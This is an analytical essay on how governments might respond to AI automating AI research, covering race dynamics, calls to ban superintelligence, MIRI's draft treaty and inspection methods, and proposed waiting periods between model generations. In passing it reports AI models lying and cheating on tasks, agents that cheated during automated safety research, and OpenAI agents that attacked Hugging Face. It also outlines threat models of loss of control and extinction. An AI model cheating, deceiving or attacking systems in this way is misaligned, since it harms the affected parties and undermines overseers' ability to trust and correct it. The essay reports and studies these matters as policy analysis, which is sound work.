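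But the calculation assumes that racing improves the democracy's chances. If the rival responds by racing too, the chances may return to 50%, leaving only the extra danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The calculation also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Other cities' hurry is no evidence of what is inside, so it is a poor reason to pull in the biggest horse. Grace argues that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest, and that the politicians' argument works only if it is.

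Whether China is racing towards an intelligence explosion is also uncertain. A Chinese professor in the interview study by Field and colleagues said in 2025 that companies there mostly want to make money from applications, and that people on the social network Weibo consider an explosion impossible or years away. But some Chinese executives have larger ambitions. The head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

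Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite Wu's plan as the standard objection to an American pause and answer it with a model. In the model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. If both states think a catastrophe would be only moderately bad, and neither is far ahead, both race. If both think it would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest, even if the other races. In some intermediate cases, both would pause if they trusted each other; in others, a cautious leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake.

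Cruz and Schumer should worry about the last case, and the model shows that it can happen. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, and even they think the room for a pause is currently limited. More hopefully, they claim that this room grows as governments come to see loss of control as a worse outcome. If so, a democracy that fears an authoritarian rival has a reason to persuade that rival of the danger as well as to compete with it.

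### What other AI researchers think

Clune, Socher and Pachocki all have careers and money at stake. Field and colleagues interviewed a more varied group of 25 people: seven researchers at frontier developers, four who used to work at one, nine academics, and five from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Their most common worry, in 18 of the transcripts, was that it would make every other danger from AI worse. In 17, people feared an adaptation lag, in which AI develops faster than institutions can respond or anyone can understand it. Only six raised the concentration of power, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. The interviewers asked open questions, so people who didn't mention power may still worry about it.

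Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Many more doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, and 16 transcripts contain technical reasons for expecting slower growth. Many of these researchers evidently thought that automating AI research was dangerous even if it never led to an explosion.

Company staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company staff attributed the difference to having watched sceptical predictions fail and to leaders who encouraged them to discuss the subject, whereas one PhD student said that raising it at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies attract believers and have to impress investors. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show that company staff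 have so far been closer to right about whether AI would soon do much of the work, but whether an explosion will follow is still disputed.

Twenty out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole profession, because the interviewers found ten participants through personal contacts, including a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and chose seven because they had published on the subject. One of the authors, David Krueger, also has strong views. He told the magazine Foom that it was "unconscionable" for a large machine-learning conference to host a workshop on recursive self-improvement as if it were an obscure mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, answered that the field was at an early stage and that safety research would be very welcome.

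The participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI developer crossed them. One said that red lines could block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. Almost all favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far each company has automated its research. Such reports would also make it easier for competitors to hold back together, since a company can respond to a rival's cheating only if it finds out.

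## The calls for an international ban on superintelligence

Mandatory reports would let governments monitor how companies automate their research, but many scientists and public figures want governments to ban the expected result, superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. A full intelligence explosion would be illegal while the ban lasted.

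The signatories come from across the political spectrum. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its website, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected on the same petition.

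The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But it demands more than that, because a company that had convinced scientists would still need the public's support. The signatories also do not say who would decide when the consensus is broad enough, or which country's public counts.

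The institute published the statement with a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the poll doesn't show that, since people can reject unregulated development without opposing a race. The 64% is better evidence of public support for a ban, though it comes from an organisation that campaigns for one. A year later, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found similar unease in the United States, but people who think AI is developing too fast may want it slowed rather than stopped.

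Politicians have begun to respond. In September 2026, US lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This goes further than the statement, which sets conditions for ending the ban it calls for. In November, the head of the United Nations urged countries to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*).

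### The case that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a stricter case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others summarize MIRI's reasoning in four premises in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

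The least controversial claim is that developers do not write an AI system's aims. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can read the model's aims from those numbers or set its aims by hand. An optimist can reply that developers don't need to do either, because they can train a model to behave well without understanding how it does so. This works most of the time with today's models.

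MIRI's next premise is that training doesn't reliably produce the aims developers want. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' best efforts. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are a more serious example. But companies also find such faults and train against them. The evidence shows that current alignment methods are unreliable, not that they will fail in every superintelligence.

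The third premise is that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone. It might do so to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Critics can answer that other AI systems might restrain it, or that its aims might allow people to survive. Chan and colleagues describe delays from experiments and supply chains, but these would help only if people could use the time to regain control.

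Finally, MIRI argues that people would have only one chance to solve the hardest alignment problems, because those problems will probably appear only in systems too powerful to stop. The main reply is that somewhat weaker AI could solve them first. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may not be able to solve the problems quickly and more capable ones are more dangerous to rely on. Anthropic's experiment with automated safety research gives both sides some support, because the agents far outperformed the human researchers but also cheated.

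The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who fully accepts the first and gives each of the others an independent 80% chance should put the risk at about 51%, far from the certainty in the book's title. But the case for a ban doesn't require certainty. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task.

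### What the draft treaty would forbid

MIRI published the draft treaty in November 2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

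The draft limits how much computation goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

Training some existing models took more operations than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using such models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. A technical body could make exceptions, for example medical AI and self-driving cars.

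Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. A limit on computation avoids this problem, as well as a dispute over how to define superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's press release defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the wording on the statement's website is "essentially all".

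To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. A cluster of 16 could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory. This is practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

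Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspicious site to inspectors within 24 hours, but only after an Executive Council had unanimously approved the inspection. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could block inspections on its own territory. To compensate, both countries' intelligence services would check compliance independently. Both governments would probably reject a stronger inspector, but their vetoes leave formal inspections weakest in the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

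Members could begin by punishing violators with sanctions and visa bans, then move to cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose as a deterrent, but with written rules. An attacker would have to state its purpose and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft also allows strikes on countries outside the treaty, which would have made no such promise and may have nuclear weapons.

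### Why the treaty has to restrict research

A limit on computation works only if the same amount of computation keeps producing roughly the same kind of model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. The treaty's two limits differ by a factor of 100. If research continued at that pace, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one that was banned when the treaty began after

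ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

If AI made algorithmic research ten times faster, this would take about five months. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold.

A software-driven explosion makes this problem much worse because it needs no new chips. If a treaty restricted chips but not research, AI systems doing research on legal hardware could make its limits obsolete. MIRI therefore proposes also banning research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Treaty members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. The closest precedent is a 1946 US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private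 company.

The treaty's limits on research would be the hardest part to check, because an algorithm takes up almost no space and a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI. MIRI hopes to monitor researchers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But millions of people have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI, and most of what they do is harmless. It will often be hard to tell work on a better medical model from work on a better general one.

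AI systems that do AI research have made MIRI's treaty even harder to enforce since it was written. Scher and colleagues thought that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could focus on the training of new ones. Anthropic's measurements in 2026 suggest that this is no longer true. A treaty signed now would also have to stop people from using existing models for banned research, and MIRI expects such controls to be more invasive.

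### What inspectors can and cannot see

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed study of the inspection problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, because checking smaller ones would intrude on ordinary computing. An inspector would have to establish four things: that a country describes its declared computing honestly, that this computing follows the rules, that the declared chips do nothing else, and that the country has no hidden chips. A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the other three achieves little.

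Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 chips may be very difficult to find. A government could build a large site underground, but many construction workers and suppliers would know about it.

Inspectors who find a data center still need to learn what its chips are doing, since the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical: security features inside the chips could record their work, separate devices could sample the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure power use to check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. With the sensors, inspectors could also rerun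 random parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and see whether the results match. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and espionage.

Combining several detection methods helps a great deal if they fail independently. For illustration, if three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But the failures may not be independent, because a government that hides a project well may defeat several methods at once.

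The technical methods for verifying compliance are not ready. Security features in chips have a poor record, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's. Replacing four million insecure AI chips could cost $120 billion. Separate devices would work with existing chips, but inspectors might need millions of them, and a small violation could go undetected within the margin of error. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews much sooner, but Baker and colleagues warn that automation may leave fewer people who know enough to reveal a violation.

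Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities and uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips can be made in only a few factories, and a large project needs a lot of them. Treaties can also exclude activities that are hard to detect, as the 1963 test ban did with underground nuclear tests.

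The comparison with nuclear treaties has limits. Unlike a kilogram of uranium, whose explosive power is fixed, a thousand chips can train a better model every year. Nuclear treaties have also survived failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure.

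Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to keep a given capability out of reach forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification mainly to oversee the most advanced systems while people prepare defences. MIRI hopes that restricting research would make a much longer ban possible. How long a ban could last therefore depends mostly on the restriction on research, which is the hardest rule to check.

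### *AI 2040*: a slower route to superintelligence

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project would slow the development of superintelligence rather than forbid it. They became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their new scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and they call it Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

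*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the two governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. They use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Life still changes very fast, with economic growth roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans doing paid work by the mid-2030s. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast would probably dislike this "slowdown" as well.

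Plan A needs many of the same mechanisms as MIRI's treaty. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI, so neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. But Plan A lets AI keep improving, which has two advantages over a halt. Researchers can study alignment in more capable systems, and a secret project gains less because the official project it has to overtake is also advancing.

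The disadvantage is that each permitted advance brings AI closer to doing all AI research by itself. A government that broke the agreement in 2038 could set off an intelligence explosion much sooner than one that broke MIRI's treaty, which would stop AI well before it could do this. The date is also only part of a scenario, and if alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the governments would have to keep waiting and Plan A would begin to resemble a ban.

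### Objections to a ban

The most direct objection to a ban is that people will die while they wait for cures. The death figures in Bostrom's paper imply that about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths if it went well, and a ban would remove a 10% risk of extinction. Counting only people alive today, a delay of more than about 13 years (10 divided by 0.75) would then lose more lives than the ban saved. Scher and colleagues want governments to be ready for a halt of decades. To justify a halt that long, they need to assume a higher risk, give some weight to future generations, or expect cures from another source.

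Supporters of a ban expect cures to come from specialised AI instead. The signatories quoted by Hardin want AI tools that solve particular problems in medicine and energy, and MIRI's treaty would allow research on drug discovery and diagnosis. This is a good answer if specialised tools can achieve most of what superintelligence would. Nobody knows whether they can, and a strict ban on general research might also slow work on specialised tools.

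Another objection is that honest countries would stop while others cheated. MIRI answers that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. That reasoning is sound for a government that agrees with MIRI, but one that puts the risk at 2% may see a ban as a chance to get ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

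A ban would also give governments powers they could abuse. Officials would track researchers, restrict what they publish and inspect private data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if the only alternative to a ban is an unregulated race, but it is less persuasive against a slower path with independent audits, which would need fewer police powers. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification should cover only large-scale computing, that several parties should have to agree before anyone can disable a country's chips remotely, and that governments should not develop better lie detectors for interviews, because they could misuse them elsewhere.

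Bostrom's fear that a pause might never end applies especially here. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. But the ban would keep them from studying more capable systems, where MIRI itself says the hardest problems appear. Success with weaker systems might never convince a cautious government, and both the United States and China would have to agree to change the treaty.

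Scher and colleagues reply that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and that leaders can shorten it if they learn that less time is enough. The treaty would require a review conference every three years, and an internationally monitored project could eventually resume development cautiously. These provisions give governments regular chances to end the ban, but no test for deciding when to end it. Governments would find it easier to agree on such a test before the ban began, when none of them knew whom an early end would favour.

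## The proposed speed limit on AI that improves AI

Governments that want neither a ban nor an unrestricted race could let AI development continue at a slower pace. In August 2026, the blog Noahpinion described the biggest question in this debate as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. The best-known plan for curbing it comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had rejected the idea at the start of that year.

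### How Amodei changed his mind

In January, Amodei (2026) argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable." He wrote that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology has so much economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement to slow down.

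By June his company, Anthropic, was more open to the idea. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought this would be harder than controlling missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. One company could pause at once, but Anthropic argued that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

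The offer required no sacrifice as long as nobody could check compliance, and its timing made people suspicious. Scientific American pointed out that it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. One critic in the article thought a joint pause was hopeless even without China, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

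Amodei had argued for regulation for years, and in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also proposed new powers for governments. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises the essay as a call for outside testing of powerful models. Under the proposal, governments could block or reverse the deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three.

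On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, so someone who thought it too early to slow down could still sign, on the grounds that the tools would take time to build and might be needed later.

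Amodei borrowed the phrase in September for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

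These are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't answer his own January objection that one is impossible. His plan partly addresses that objection by asking for less. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Democracies would coordinate first, and the United States would keep restricting chip exports to China. He has changed his mind about slowing down, but in November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

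### What to do with the extra time

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought they had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so studying them would have taught researchers little about preventing later dangers. Today's models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from them. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

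The answer is plausible, and the thousand or so transcripts from the Hugging Face attack are the sort of evidence he means. But if each generation teaches researchers more than the last, someone can always argue that slowing down would be more useful one generation later.

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
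2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. In some countries, government supervisors already work alongside bank staff in this way. Amodei's best argument for evaluators is an admission in his essay, which Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

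Anthropic committed to this step immediately and agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's November assessment shows a weakness of the arrangement, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Evaluators with good access can detect when a company is lying, but the public learns little unless the evaluators also have a right to publish their findings or report them to a regulator.

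The US government adopted a milder version. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Amodei welcomed it as a step towards embedded evaluators across the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

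### The November plan

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit evaluators. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. To control the overall pace of development, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. The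 plan goes beyond his June proposals by covering what companies do with models before anyone outside has seen them.

The speed limit is the part of Amodei's proposal aimed directly at an intelligence explosion. He sees no need to forbid companies from using models to write data-filtering code or make calculations on their chips more efficient, which he says they have done for years. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor, which then builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between these cases, he proposes that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

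Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay will last at least six weeks, was not caused by a security incident, and is mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

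Anthropic has also halted general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and has transferred more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

These are real costs for a company that had sold shares to the public only weeks before. But the wait is less than a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

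### What a wait does to the loop

Suppose a company takes c days to build each new model with the help of the previous one, and has to wait w days before it can use the result. If it does nothing during the wait, each generation takes

(c + w)/c = 1 + w/c

times as long as before. On a 120-day cycle, a 14-day wait adds about 12% and a 90-day wait adds 75%. The effect grows as the cycles get shorter:

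| Time to build a model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.12 times as long | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 60 days | 1.23 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 30 days | 1.47 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 days | 2.4 | 7 | 10 |

A fixed wait between generations holds back a fast loop but hardly affects a slow one. With a 90-day wait, a company could get through at most four generations a year, however quickly its AI worked. Ord argues that growth cannot run away to infinity if each generation takes some minimum time. The law would set that minimum instead of leaving it to the length of training runs. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding up too much.

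But researchers would not sit idle for 90 days. They could carry on with the previous model, and the cost of the wait then depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days sets the company back by

w · (1 − 1/s) days.

A 90-day wait delays research by 18 days if the new model would make research 25% faster, 45 days if it would double the speed, and 81 days if it would make research ten times faster. The speed limit still has the most effect when the jump between models is largest, but it is much weaker than the table suggests.

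More detailed analyses give similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, again because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent models.

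The simple formula gives a similar answer. Six generations that each make research 1.5 times as fast would take a company to about eleven times its present pace. A 60-day wait would add a delay of 20 days per generation, or 120 days in all. With these numbers, gaining even one extra year would require a wait of at least six months. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would not provide the year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk, unless the agency soon made the wait much longer.

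Lifland also has a low opinion of the six-week pretraining delay. He calculates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since six weeks is a large part of a commercial lead, but research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start with better methods.

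Besides postponing superintelligence, the wait could let safety researchers use the new model while capabilities researchers still used the old one. That would partly offset the advantage that capabilities research has from being easier to automate. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year in the first months with a new system. At that rate, 90 days of work would remove about a quarter of the risk, and 14 days less than a twentieth. The rate is a guess, but anyone who agrees with him that early work on the real system is the most valuable has a reason to want the longer wait.

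### Which models and which work

Much would depend on how the law defined "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose it covered any model at least 20% better than the one before, on some agreed scale. A company could then deploy ten versions, each 5% better than the last, and end up with a model 63% better than the one it started with, without having to wait.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more careful version. It compares each new model with the last one that completed its waiting period, so small steps add up. In the example above, the fourth 5% step would trigger the rule. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor, and could use the model only for safety testing until the required number of days had passed. This gives evaluators something definite to check, but they would still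 need access to the company's logs to find out whether anyone had used the model early.

It also matters when the clock starts. Training takes months, and developers save many versions along the way. If a 90-day clock started with an early version, it could run out on the day a three-month training run ended. If it started only with the final version, every last-minute repair would restart it, even one that made the model safer. One compromise is to start with any version similar enough to the final one, but people would then argue about what counts as similar.

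A rule about new models can also miss improvements that don't require a new model. A company could run more copies of an old model, give them better tools or let them work together more effectively, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Groups of agents are also harder to test quickly, which is one reason annawang thinks the wait may have to grow.

Exemptions for safety work are the hardest to define. Anthropic's trial excludes only research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so the same experiment may be allowed or forbidden depending on its purpose. A better way to detect cheating, for example, makes a model more trustworthy, but it also improves the training signal and may produce a more capable successor. A law that forbade all such work would waste the time the wait is meant to provide, but allowing all of it would give companies a reason to label their research as safety work.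 Evaluators could judge the doubtful cases one by one, but only if they understood the work about as well as the company's staff.

Emergencies require another exception, since a company may need its newest model to stop an attack already under way. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could release one named version for one incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the decision. This exception seems narrow enough to prevent most abuse.

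### Other ways to limit the pace

Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but would make it longer. The AI Futures Project has also suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for this research. A cap avoids most arguments about definitions, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can rank models. It also covers small improvements and larger teams of agents. If computing power has a weight of two thirds in research, as Ho and Whitfill assume, halving it would slow progress to about 63% of its previous pace, even if research labour stayed the same. However, inspectors would have to separate research from work for customers, which can run on the same chips.

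He is more doubtful about blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Nobody can yet assess these risks reliably, so every decision would be open to dispute. He still wants the government to have that power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Chan and colleagues offer a broader list of policies and do not commit to one mechanism. Their first priority is to keep governments informed. Companies would report standard measures, such as the share of research that AI carries out, how they divide their spending between people and computing, and how they oversee the AI systems that do research. This information would help regulators set any later speed limit, because they cannot sensibly choose between 60 and 90 days without knowing how long a research cycle takes.

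Their second priority is to steer and constrain an explosion. One option is to limit how far capabilities may increase within a given time. This is more direct than a waiting period, and a company could not avoid it by taking many small steps. But it requires a trustworthy measure of capability, and METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times. A waiting period is crude, but everyone can check it. Chan and colleagues also suggest options for pausing specific research jobs in data centres and keeping some AI researchers on isolated networks, which would make the systems themselves less dangerous instead of only spacing them out.

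The third priority is to adapt. Governments should prepare emergency plans, stockpile defences against engineered diseases, and give courts, legislatures and citizens AI tools that can expose abuses of power. A few extra months would help only if these preparations had already begun, because institutions take years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

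### Who supports the limit and who would gain from it

Other heads of AI companies joined Amodei's September call within days (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In early December, OpenAI's leaders said that companies should have to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

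Companies give up little by supporting a general call, and these companies are still competing. Constantin notes that one day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. Hassabis may still be sincere, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma can race while wanting a rule that stops everyone.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told CBS News in September that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested a researcher's much-discussed resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". He called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations*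 (2026) also raises the possibility that the companies want rules to protect their position and block newcomers.

Amodei has a stake in the outcome. A wait that binds everyone would let Anthropic slow down without losing its place, and a rich company can more easily afford expensive audits. But Anthropic uses AI heavily in its own research, so a limit on that use would set it back considerably. Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they obey the law. A company looking for protection would usually ask for the opposite. But his essay doesn't commit anyone to the wording of a bill, and the details could easily favour some companies over others.

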